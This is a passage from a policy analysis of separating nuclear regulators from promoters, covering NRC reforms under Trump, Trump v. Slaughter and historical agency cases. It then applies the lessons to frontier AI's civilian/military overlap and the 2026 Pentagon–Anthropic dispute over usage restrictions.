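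The text of the Act is compatible with the 1974 separation, since no regulator should impose limits that serve no purpose. The mission statement is closer to promotion, because every refusal counts against an agency that measures itself by deployment. It is still much milder than the AEC's instruction to encourage widespread participation in the industry.

#### White House review of rules

In February 2025 Trump signed an executive order on "so-called" independent agencies. According to Stein, it requires them to submit regulatory decisions to the White House before making them final. Executive departments had long been required to do this for their important rules. The NRC's October 2026 rule on test reactors, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, has a section on this White House review.

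The review lets the President delay or change a rule without firing anyone. The commissioners still vote on individual licenses, but those votes depend on what the rules require.

#### Executive Order 14300

Trump's order of May 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), went much further. He wanted the country's nuclear capacity to grow from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. Although Congress had created the NRC so that the nuclear regulator would not have to promote nuclear energy, Trump complained that it had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks "instead of efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy".

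The main instructions were:

- Decide on a new reactor within 18 months, and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. The clock may stop only if the applicant is at fault.
- Enforce the deadlines by capping the hourly fees the NRC can collect.
- Propose a "wholesale revision" of its regulations within nine months and finish it within 18, by November 23, 2026.
- Reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk, and consult the Defense Department, DOE and the Environmental Protection Agency on new limits.
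- Weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.
- Reorganize and cut staff, in consultation with a team from Trump's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), though the licensing of new reactors could gain people.

The fee cap turns one of the NRC's protections into a means of pressure, because a review that overruns will cost the agency money. The cap could discourage idle delay, but reviewers who find a serious problem in the seventeenth month will have to investigate it knowing the applicant may not have to pay for the extra work.

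The order requires consultation with DOE and the Defense Department only on radiation limits. For reactors those departments have already tested, a different provision gives them more influence over licensing by directing the NRC not to revisit risks they have addressed. According to Stein, the head of the DOGE team at the NRC caused an outcry when he reportedly said he expected the agency to "rubberstamp" such designs.

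#### The firing of Christopher Hanson

When Trump signed the order, the White House said it would not remove any of the five commissioners (NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*). Three weeks later, on June 13, he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman whose term ran until 2029. Hanson was the first NRC commissioner a President had ever fired, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

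The e-mail dismissing him gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (*President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). That is a disagreement over policy, which was not grounds for removal under the 1974 Act.

The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that supports nuclear power, also objected, warning that arbitrary removals created uncertainty that could delay new reactors. Utility Dive pointed out that the chairman's term was about to end as well, which could have left the commission with only the three members it needs to act.

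### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025, Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 on June 29, 2026.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could not limit the President's reasons for firing members of the FTC, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such limits. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, who needs officials to help him use it but cannot be responsible to voters for what they do if he cannot dismiss them. He reasoned that FTC members exercise the President's power because the agency writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases and sues in court.

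Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

The NRC was not a party to the case, but the law protects its members from removal in the same words it uses for the FTC's. Like the FTC's members, they also write binding rules and decide cases involving private companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now remove the members of dozens of such commissions at will. A court is unlikely to treat the NRC differently.

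The Court made or left room for several exceptions:

- **The Federal Reserve.** In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, the Court upheld the protection of the central bank's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition". The NRC, which descends from an agency created in 1946, can hardly claim a similar one. The Court left in place an order keeping Governor Lisa Cook in office during her lawsuit, and Ballotpedia notes that whether Trump had cause to remove her is still undecided.
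- **Specialized courts.** The justices did not decide whether Congress may protect the judges of bodies such as the Tax Court.
- **Bodies without executive power.** Congress may still be able to protect the members of a purely advisory board. If so, the safety experts whose jobs are most secure will be the ones who cannot order anything.
- **Lower-ranking officials.** The Court did not say whether the President can directly fire people whom an agency's leaders appoint. The answer could affect the NRC's hearing boards, whose members the commission approves.

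### The rules in late 2026

The NRC started more than 25 rulemakings to carry out Executive Order 14300. Some were final by the November deadline, but Chairman Ho Nieh had said in September that the work would run "well into next year" (Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

| Rule | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of advanced reactors | Final, March 2026 | Offers a new, voluntary route that relies more on calculating the probability of accidents |
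| Test data from DOE and Defense reactors | Final, October 2026 | Lets applicants reuse the data |
| Contested hearings | Final, November 3, for cases announced from December 3 | Sets deadlines for hearings and decisions |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Takes effect February 1, 2027, unless there are significant objections | Cuts the committee's work to what the law requires |
| General reactor licensing | Proposed July 1, 2026 | Would revise most stages of a plant's life, from siting to dismantling |

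The advanced reactor rule came from a 2019 law, but the NRC completed it after Trump's order and dropped a draft requirement that companies keep the public's radiation doses from a plant's releases as low as reasonably achievable. The final version requires companies to control and monitor the releases. The NRC says its general radiation standards are enough, but it has proposed changing those too.

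In the hearings rule, by contrast, the NRC dropped two proposals. One would have limited which non-lawyers could represent a citizens' group. The other would have made opponents argue the substance of a complaint before the hearing board had agreed to consider it.

The agency is doing this work with fewer experienced people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", and that interns and fellows would replace them. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the White House budget for fiscal year 2027 would remove nearly 200 more positions. Losing experienced staff may weaken the NRC's independence as much as a change in the law would, because an agency that can't check a company's or DOE's analysis has to accept it.

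### Accountability or a return to promotion?

Supporters of the changes argue that the NRC had nearly stopped reactor construction and that voters should be able to hold someone responsible for the agency. Trump wrote in his order that only two reactors authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. That figure exaggerates the NRC's role, because utilities had already stopped ordering reactors by 1978 and cheap natural gas later undercut a second round of plans to build them.

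Stein has better evidence of a problem among the commissioners themselves. After Congress demanded reforms in 2019, they took an average of 270 days to vote on policies and rules their staff had submitted. Their own procedures allowed 18 to 60 days, and they met that deadline only a fifth of the time. Sometimes a single commissioner blocked a proposal by not voting. The public had no practical way to punish commissioners for this, and no President tried to.

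A President could already fire a commissioner for inefficiency or neglect of duty. If Trump thought Hanson was holding up votes, he could have said so and defended the claim in court. A President needs at-will removal only to fire members who do their work but reach conclusions the President dislikes. Firing members can also make delays worse, because one member who doesn't vote has more power on a commission of three than on a commission of five. Stein found that votes took longer from 2016 to 2018, when the NRC had only three members.

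The opposite reading is that the White House has brought the promotion of nuclear power back into the regulator's work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September 2026 that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC. Nieh rejected this, telling Reuters that the NRC follows the administration's general policies, as other executive agencies do, but makes its own regulatory decisions and will take more than 18 months if safety requires it.

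Nieh is right to draw this distinction. An elected President has a good claim to influence the general rules, because how much risk the country should accept in return for electricity is a political question. His wishes have no bearing on whether a particular cooling system will work. But the same commissioners decide both questions, and he can now probably fire them over either. Nobody has shown that the White House has dictated a finding about a particular reactor. Still, a commissioner who doubts a project the White House favors has much more to lose than in 2024, and the public will find it harder to tell whether a vote for it was sincere.

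A later President who opposed nuclear energy could use the same power to fire commissioners who approved reactors, so developers who gain from the change today have some reason to worry about it.

### What Congress can still put into law

Congress probably can no longer protect members of the NRC, or of a new AI commission that made and enforced rules, from being fired for displeasing the President. It can still decide what must happen before an agency acts. The Congressional Research Service lists quorums, larger voting majorities, required procedures and Senate confirmation among the remaining tools.

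Requiring four votes to license a reactor could restore some of what the party limit was supposed to do. At present a President could fire the members from the other party, leave their seats empty and run the NRC with three from his own. With the four-vote rule, he would need at least one member from outside his party to approve a license. The Senate would also gain power, because it could refuse to confirm replacements for members he had fired.

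The drawback is that the agency might be unable to act, as has happened to the board that reviews safety at the nuclear weapons plants. Whether this protects the public depends on the decision being blocked. A new reactor cannot start without a license, so a President who wants reactors would have to keep enough commissioners in office. But a commission that cannot act also could not adopt a new safety rule for plants that are already running. Congress should therefore require a large majority only for granting permission, and let a smaller number of members tighten a rule or shut down a dangerous plant.

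Required procedures protect the evidence even if they can't protect the commissioners. Congress can require public hearings, written reasons and independent technical review, and a court can overturn a decision that skipped them. The requirement to take public comments had some effect on the October rule. After critics warned that the rule could lower safety standards, the NRC added a provision confirming that the standards had not changed.

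The advisory committee's experience shows why such duties need to be in a statute. Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee to the minimum the law allowed, and the November rule does so. The Vanguard USA reports that the committee will lose its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research and its right to propose a rule and get an answer within 90 days. The NRC will also no longer have to send it license renewal applications. The agency could remove these duties because they came from its own rules. Only Congress can remove the reviews of new reactors, which it has required by law since 1957. The House has passed a bill to write the order's limits on the committee into law, but the Senate has not yet acted on it.

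## Whether separating regulators from promoters improves regulation

Congress took nuclear promotion away from the regulator because it thought an agency with both jobs would neglect safety. Economic theory supports that fear, and federal agencies that combine regulation with other work tend to perform worse than those that don't. But the NRC was failing at safety within five years of the split. Critics later accused it of being so cautious that it stopped the country from building reactors.

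### Why one job crowds out the other

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. One example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expect this to make teachers spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Similarly, a factory worker paid by the piece may make more pieces but of lower quality, or wear out the machine.

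In a simplified version of their formula, the staff of a nuclear agency put effort *t₁* into licensing plants and *t₂* into preventing accidents. They choose the two amounts to maximize

α₁*t₁* + α₂*t₂* − C(*t₁* + *t₂*)

Here α₁ and α₂ are the rewards for each kind of effort, and C is the burden of the total effort on the staff. An hour of either task is equally burdensome, so the staff spend every hour on the task with the larger reward. In practice the shift would be less extreme but in the same direction.

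Licensed plants are easier to count than avoided accidents, because a year without an accident may be due to careful oversight or to luck. Commissioners can earn praise, larger budgets and friendlier hearings in Congress for visible results. It is also much easier to check whether reviews met a deadline, like the 18 months in Trump's 2025 order, than whether they were done well.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found two remedies. An employer can weaken the reward for the measurable task, even to the point of paying a fixed wage, or it can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. The breakup of the AEC only roughly resembles the second remedy, because the NRC still issued licenses and Congress could still count them. Separation removes the pressure to favor licensing only if the people who judge the regulator stop rewarding it for issuing licenses.

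### An invented example

A regulator can also be too strict. Suppose an agency is considering five plants, each of which would bring $100 million in benefits if nothing went wrong. The expected harm from a plant is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage. Plant C, for instance, has a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that does $8 billion in damage, so its expected harm is $80 million.

The agency approves a plant when *w* × benefit is greater than expected harm, where *w* is the weight it gives a dollar of benefit relative to a dollar of harm. The numbers are invented.

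| Plant | Expected harm | Promoter (*w* = 2) | Balanced agency (*w* = 1) | Narrow regulator (*w* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 million | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| B | $40 million | Approves | Approves | Refuses |
| C | $80 million | Approves | Approves | Refuses |
| D | $130 million | Approves | Refuses | Refuses |
| E | $190 million | Approves | Refuses | Refuses |
| **Total benefit minus harm** | | **$55 million** | **$175 million** | **$95 million** |

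The promoter approves two plants that do more harm than good, while the narrow regulator rejects two that would have been worth building. If *w* fell to zero, the narrow regulator would reject any plant with any risk. It does better than the promoter here only because plants D and E are so dangerous. If their expected harms were $110 million and $120 million, the promoter's total would be $145 million, higher than the narrow regulator's.

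Taking promotion away from an agency should lower *w*, but *w* could fall below 1, because the public will blame a regulator for an accident at a plant it approved, while hardly anyone will notice the electricity lost when it refuses a plant.

An agency that doesn't overvalue plants can still make the promoter's mistakes if it underestimates their risk. If the true chance of an accident at Plant C were 1 in 50, its expected harm would be $160 million, and an agency that believed the lower figure would wrongly approve the plant even with *w* at 1. The AEC's mistake with Fermi 1 was closer to this kind, because the commissioners were too ready to believe that research would settle the open questions. A regulator therefore needs its own evidence about risk as well as freedom from promotional duties.

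### Federal agencies compared

Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office graded almost every federal program, partly on whether it met its goals. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012) turned those results into scores from 0 to 100 for 144 agencies.

| Kind of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has another major job | 38 | 47.9 |

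The mixed agencies scored about 9 points lower than all the others combined, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 2 percent of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points when Carrigan accounted for each agency's funding and political leanings, and again when he compared agencies within the same department.

The mixed agencies' regulatory programs averaged 49.0 and their other programs 48.2, so both did badly. If the agencies had neglected regulation to concentrate on their other work, the regulatory programs should have scored lower than the others. The scores therefore fit poorly with the idea that one task simply drains effort from the other.

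Confusion about goals is a more likely cause, though Carrigan found that it explained only part of the performance gap. In a survey, employees of mixed agencies were somewhat less likely to say they knew how their work related to the agency's goals. Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), attributes much of the trouble to agencies having to take conflicting stances toward the same people, as the AEC did when it courted utilities as partners and then had to judge their safety plans.

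These scores are weak evidence about safety, though. They measure whether programs met goals the agencies had agreed on with the budget office, and a regulator with easy goals could score well and still miss a serious danger. The sample is also small, with eleven pure regulators. And Congress may give mixed jobs to agencies that already have hard problems, in which case they would score badly however it organized them.

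Even if combining the two roles lowers an agency's performance, dividing the agency may make things worse. *Clarity or collaboration* (Carrigan, 2017) uses a mathematical model to show that one agency can do better than two when the tasks need close coordination. Congress faced this question after the financial crisis, when critics wanted to take bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve. The Fed's leaders answered that supervising banks gave them information they needed to set monetary policy. Congress left bank supervision with the Fed but gave consumer protection to a new bureau.

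### The NRC before Three Mile Island

The NRC's record is the most direct test of the 1974 split, and the early results were poor. According to the Kemeny Commission's 1979 *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, a sitting NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The investigators concluded that the agency was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given safety primary consideration. They also found, as quoted by Longstreth and colleagues, that "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" survived in key offices below the top.

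The NRC had a procedure that made plants easier to license. If a safety problem affected several plants, the staff could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. In 1976, during the review of the Three Mile Island reactor that later failed, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked for more study of possible accidents, including unlikely ones. The staff labeled this a generic issue, and the NRC gave the plant its operating license two years later with the issue unresolved.

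The NRC had also kept the AEC's two-step licensing, and the Kemeny investigators thought that what companies had already spent by the second step could make the NRC reluctant to order major changes.

Other failures had less to do with promotion and could have happened at an agency with no interest in promoting nuclear power. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut off emergency cooling water during an incident, much as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. An NRC inspector tried for about five months to get his own office to take the problem seriously. He finally met with two commissioners, who thought it deserved more attention, only a week before the Three Mile Island accident. The main inspector for the Three Mile Island reactor had just completed an inspection by reading records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment.

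The old outlook probably survived because most of the NRC's staff came from the AEC's licensing side and went on doing the same work. The split also gave Congress no better way to see whether they were preventing accidents.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC (1979) told Congress it agreed with most of the Kemeny recommendations, and it became much stricter. It put two resident inspectors at every plant and set up an office to study operating experience. In 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as in 1978, according to Longstreth and colleagues. Since the NRC was equally separate from promotion in both years, something else must explain the change, and the accident is the obvious candidate. The split may still have helped, since an agency that also promoted nuclear power would have had more reason to play down what went wrong.

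### Offshore drilling

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused several million barrels of oil to spill into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, regulated drilling safety, but it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected what they owed the government. About a month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the agency because its missions conflicted. By October 2011 separate offices handled revenue, leasing and safety.

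Carrigan thinks the structure of the Minerals Management Service contributed less to the Deepwater Horizon disaster than Salazar believed. The revenue collectors worked far from the safety staff and had little influence over them. Leasing and safety overlapped closely, so those two functions could have conflicted. But the government had deliberately combined them in 1982, because two earlier agencies had duplicated some work and overlooked other tasks.

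In Carrigan's account, politicians decided whether the Minerals Management Service put leasing or safety first. From the mid-1990s, Congress held no hearings focused on the agency's safety work and directed its budget increases mainly to leasing. In 2006 it ordered the agency to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. Opinion polls showed that the public had also come to favor economic growth over environmental protection. Carrigan doubts that an agency responsible only for safety would have acted very differently under the same pressure.

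This is a convincing explanation of why leasing grew so quickly, but a less convincing one of the safety rules. In 1991 the agency began discussing with the industry how companies should manage safety offshore, and it left the resulting standards voluntary until after the spill, though Congress had not ordered it to. A regulator with no leases to sell might have made them compulsory sooner, and Carrigan accepts that separation could help officials resist pressure to some extent.

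The drilling case also shows how hard safety is to measure. Offshore spills were at historically low levels until 2010, and shortly before the explosion President Obama said that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills". Carrigan points out that a good record is weak evidence of safety in an industry whose worst accidents are rare and enormous.

A drawback of the division is that leasing and safety work must be coordinated across two bodies. The department's own plan said they would need "close program coordination", which was the reason the two functions were combined in 1982.

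### Japan and American aviation

When an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan's regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Critics blamed this arrangement for the agency's closeness to the power companies. That August the government announced that it would merge the agency with the Nuclear Safety Commission and put the new regulator, now called the Nuclear Regulation Authority, under the Environment Ministry.

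The second body was in the Prime Minister's Cabinet Office, outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, but it could only advise. Japan therefore had some separation before the accident, but not in the agency with the power to give orders. The board that reviews safety at American weapons plants has the same weakness, since it too can only advise.

Japan was also already a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires an effective separation between the functions of a nuclear regulator and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The treaty does not require the regulator and the promoter to be in different ministries, so a government with an arrangement like Japan's could claim to comply.

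Even in nuclear affairs, regulators and promoters are not always separate. The International Atomic Energy Agency both promotes nuclear technology and controls its use, and *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) examines this dual mission for lessons about AI. Promotion gives the agency something to offer governments in return for letting its inspectors in. A national regulator doesn't need such a bargain because it can refuse a license.

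Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's formal duty to promote air travel but left it in charge of safety. The agency later certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed before regulators grounded the model. Boeing's own employees had done much of the certification work on the agency's behalf. Removing the duty to promote air travel had not given the agency enough experts of its own to check that work.

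All of these cases come from investigations of disasters, which makes them a biased sample. Few people study the structure of an agency that has had no accident, so nobody knows how many mixed agencies do well, as Naval Reactors apparently has. The reforms are also hard to judge by their results, because serious accidents are so rare that it could take decades to tell whether a new regulator was better than the old one. The failures of the NRC and the aviation agency show that separation is not enough by itself, but none of the cases can show that it is useless.

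### When the regulator faces another agency

A separate regulator may still be weak if the operator is also part of the government. Konisky and Teodoro (2015) found that public agencies violated the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act more often than private firms did, and that regulators were less likely to punish the agencies severely. Giving the NRC authority over the weapons plants would therefore not have guaranteed that it treated DOE as firmly as it treats a utility.

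Lawsuits by outsiders can make up for some of this weakness, as they did at Oak Ridge in the 1980s. The law professor Eric Biber, whose argument appears in Turtle Talk's *Eric Biber (Boalt) on the Dysfunctions of Multiple-Goal Agencies* (2008), gives the example of endangered species law. Under that law, the Fish and Wildlife Service can find that another agency's project threatens a species, and citizens can sue to enforce the law. He thinks strict outside monitoring may get an agency to do at least the minimum on a goal it neglects, but with much more litigation and other friction.

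### Did the NRC stop nuclear construction?

Critics charge that the NRC was too cautious, like the narrow regulator in the worked example. The strongest evidence for this charge is how few reactors the country built after 1975, but much of the slowdown began before the NRC could have caused it. Waits for construction permits had already grown under the AEC. Longstreth and colleagues estimate that they averaged 37 months in 1970, which is higher than some other estimates. The Calvert Cliffs ruling then added about two years to the AEC's pending cases.

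Construction costs began to climb steeply in the 1970s, and utilities' reactor orders had slowed before Three Mile Island. GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* described the agency's first five years as a time of continuing cancellations and rapidly growing concern about safety.

The Three Mile Island accident slowed the building and licensing of reactors. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took about six years to go from construction permit to operating license, from June 1970 to July 1976. The second took more than thirteen, from May 1974 to August 1987. The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses after the accident, but only until February 1980, so the pause accounts for less than a year of the delay. New safety requirements probably caused more of it, since changing a half-built plant is slow and expensive. The dates alone can't show how much of the delay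 was due to the NRC and how much to the utility's money problems or management.

If American regulators were the main obstacle to cheap reactors, companies should have been able to build them in countries with lighter rules. A reader of the newsletter Roots of Progress makes this point by asking why the Mexican side of the border isn't full of nuclear plants selling power to the United States. But American rules may also have raised costs in other countries. Another reader quotes *Nuclear costs: Why do they keep rising?*, a 1992 study by Gordon MacKerron, which argues that governments find it hard to accept lower safety standards than those in the country where a reactor type originated, so American regulation in the early 1970s shaped reactor designs around the world. Those rules came mostly from the AEC, before the regulator was separated, so they are poor evidence that separation made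 it too strict.

There is better evidence that the NRC was strict about the wrong things. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin, paid by several utilities to study the agency, found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. Of the plant employees it surveyed, 41 percent reported retribution when their plants did not comply. The utilities had an interest in that result, but the NRC's own inspector general partly agreed, finding in 1995 that inspectors had no clear idea how to focus on the issues that mattered most for safety. In 1997 GAO criticized the NRC as too lenient because it had let some plants' performance decline without making them fix known safety problems.

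These complaints are compatible. An inspector can easily count missing documents and broken rules, but it is much harder to tell whether a plant is becoming more dangerous. This is the measurement problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, and it arose in an agency whose only job was regulation.

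## Why frontier AI is hard to divide into civilian and weapons programs

Congress could give the AEC's licensing to one agency and its weapons programs to another because most weapons work already had its own government-owned plants. Frontier AI has no such boundary, because a company trains one general-purpose model that businesses, civilian agencies and the armed forces all pay to use. The government can separate the civilian and military uses of that model much more easily than it could separate the work of making it.

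### What made the nuclear division workable

Bomb material is scarce, and inspectors can measure it. Only large, costly plants can produce it, and if some is stolen, an inventory will show less than the records say there should be. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original file in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

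Regulators can also use enrichment levels to help distinguish civilian uranium from weapons uranium, because a weapon typically needs uranium far more enriched than reactor fuel. Nobody has found a similar measure for AI. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software for the hospital to fix can also find it for someone who wants to break in. A regulator could measure this skill and set a limit on it, but the limit would affect defenders as much as attackers.

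The weapons program also had its own facilities, such as the plutonium production reactors. AI developers train their models on clusters of advanced chips in data centers. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs.

Finally, the government owned the weapons program before the breakup, so Congress only had to decide which agency would run it. Contractors operated the plants, but they did not own the bombs and could not set conditions on their use. Private companies own the leading AI models and employ the people who train them. The Defense Department buys access to the models, so Congress has no comparable program to transfer.

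*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They also point out that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz replies that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Drawing that lesson requires knowing which of the differences matter.

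### Two measures of dual use

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two things determine how much trouble this causes.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical characteristics, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert it from civilian to military use.

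The other is integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Long-range rockets have two main uses, launching spacecraft and striking distant targets, while ships have many. Technologies spread further when they have many uses and each additional unit is cheap.

Vaynman and Volpe developed these measures to explain arms control between countries. If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to see more of it to catch cheating. The same inspection also exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement if the technology is highly integrated. Governments can usually cope with one of these problems. When they face both, they are in what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would expose more than they can accept.

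| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreement possible if inspections are limited |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreement possible with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, satellites since the 1970s and probably AI: agreements mostly fail |

Nuclear technology is in the bottom row because a plant that makes fuel can also make bomb material. Enrichment levels help tell the two uses apart, but inspectors have to go inside to measure them. Governments accept these inspections because nuclear technology has so few uses that inspectors learn little about anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear trade secrets, but raised no security concern beyond the nuclear program.

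Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be worse on both measures. Any sign of a military purpose would be buried in a system's code, and inspectors who saw the code could learn about the many other systems that depend on it.

Satellites show how a technology's civilian and military uses can become hard to separate. In the early 1960s, American intelligence could easily tell a scientific satellite from an armed one. By the late 1970s, spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and both armies and businesses relied on satellites. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed each time.

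The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies and found six cases where, as with nuclear technology, the technology had few uses and its civilian and military forms were hard to tell apart. Arms control agreements emerged in only three of the six. Their conclusion about AI is a forecast, though events since 2023 fit it well.

The two measures also need some adjustment for a country regulating its own industry. Secrecy is less of an obstacle than it is between rival countries, because a domestic regulator can require companies to open their records and can get security clearances for its staff. It can also learn from a contract who runs a plant and why, rather than having to work out the plant's purpose from the outside. Congress divided American nuclear facilities mainly on those two grounds.

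The integration of AI into both civilian and military work remains a serious problem for domestic oversight. Nuclear technology has so few uses that Congress could list the government facilities that need a license in five entries. The military would use a general-purpose model for tasks ranging from drafting letters to choosing targets, and much of that use would be ordinary office work.

### One model under two names

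In June 2026, Anthropic released a single model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two differ in their safeguards, the limits a company puts on what its model will do.

The government was already worried about the Mythos name because an earlier model was skilled at finding software flaws. In May, Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, had called Mythos "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said officials were handling it across the whole government. The June 2026 executive order also singles out models for their cyber capabilities, whether or not they were built for military use.

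A company can sell two versions of a model, offering most of its abilities to the public and reserving the most dangerous ones for customers it has checked. This is a real division, but a much weaker one than the division between reactor fuel and a bomb. To turn fuel into bomb material, a country needs an enrichment plant and time to run it. Anthropic can change the limits on a model without building anything, and a thief who copied the weights would have what they needed to make both versions.

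### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The Defense Department depends on private companies for frontier models, and in February 2026 it came into conflict with one of them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the conflict's early history, which is largely undisputed.

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the department.

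Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for its ordinary customers. By January 2026 the military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used the model.

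In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws without foreseeing what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

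Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had other suppliers who would never claim a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

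Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, and in early March his department designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The government normally reserves that label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

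The military kept using Claude for a time after its dispute with Anthropic began. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the department required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. War with Iran broke out within days, and Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support its operations there.

#### Two courts disagree

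Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., on March 9. Early rulings left it shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. Defense contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work, but according to MeriTalk they could use it for other customers.

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one of the two designations. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivering it, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticized it in the press. Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its views. She noted that the department had kept negotiating after the break and had told Anthropic that they were "very close", which did not suggest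 a real fear of sabotage.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send it updates. The majority also held that this law did not require the department to show malice, and that the designation resulted from the failed contract talks, not from Anthropic's public statements.

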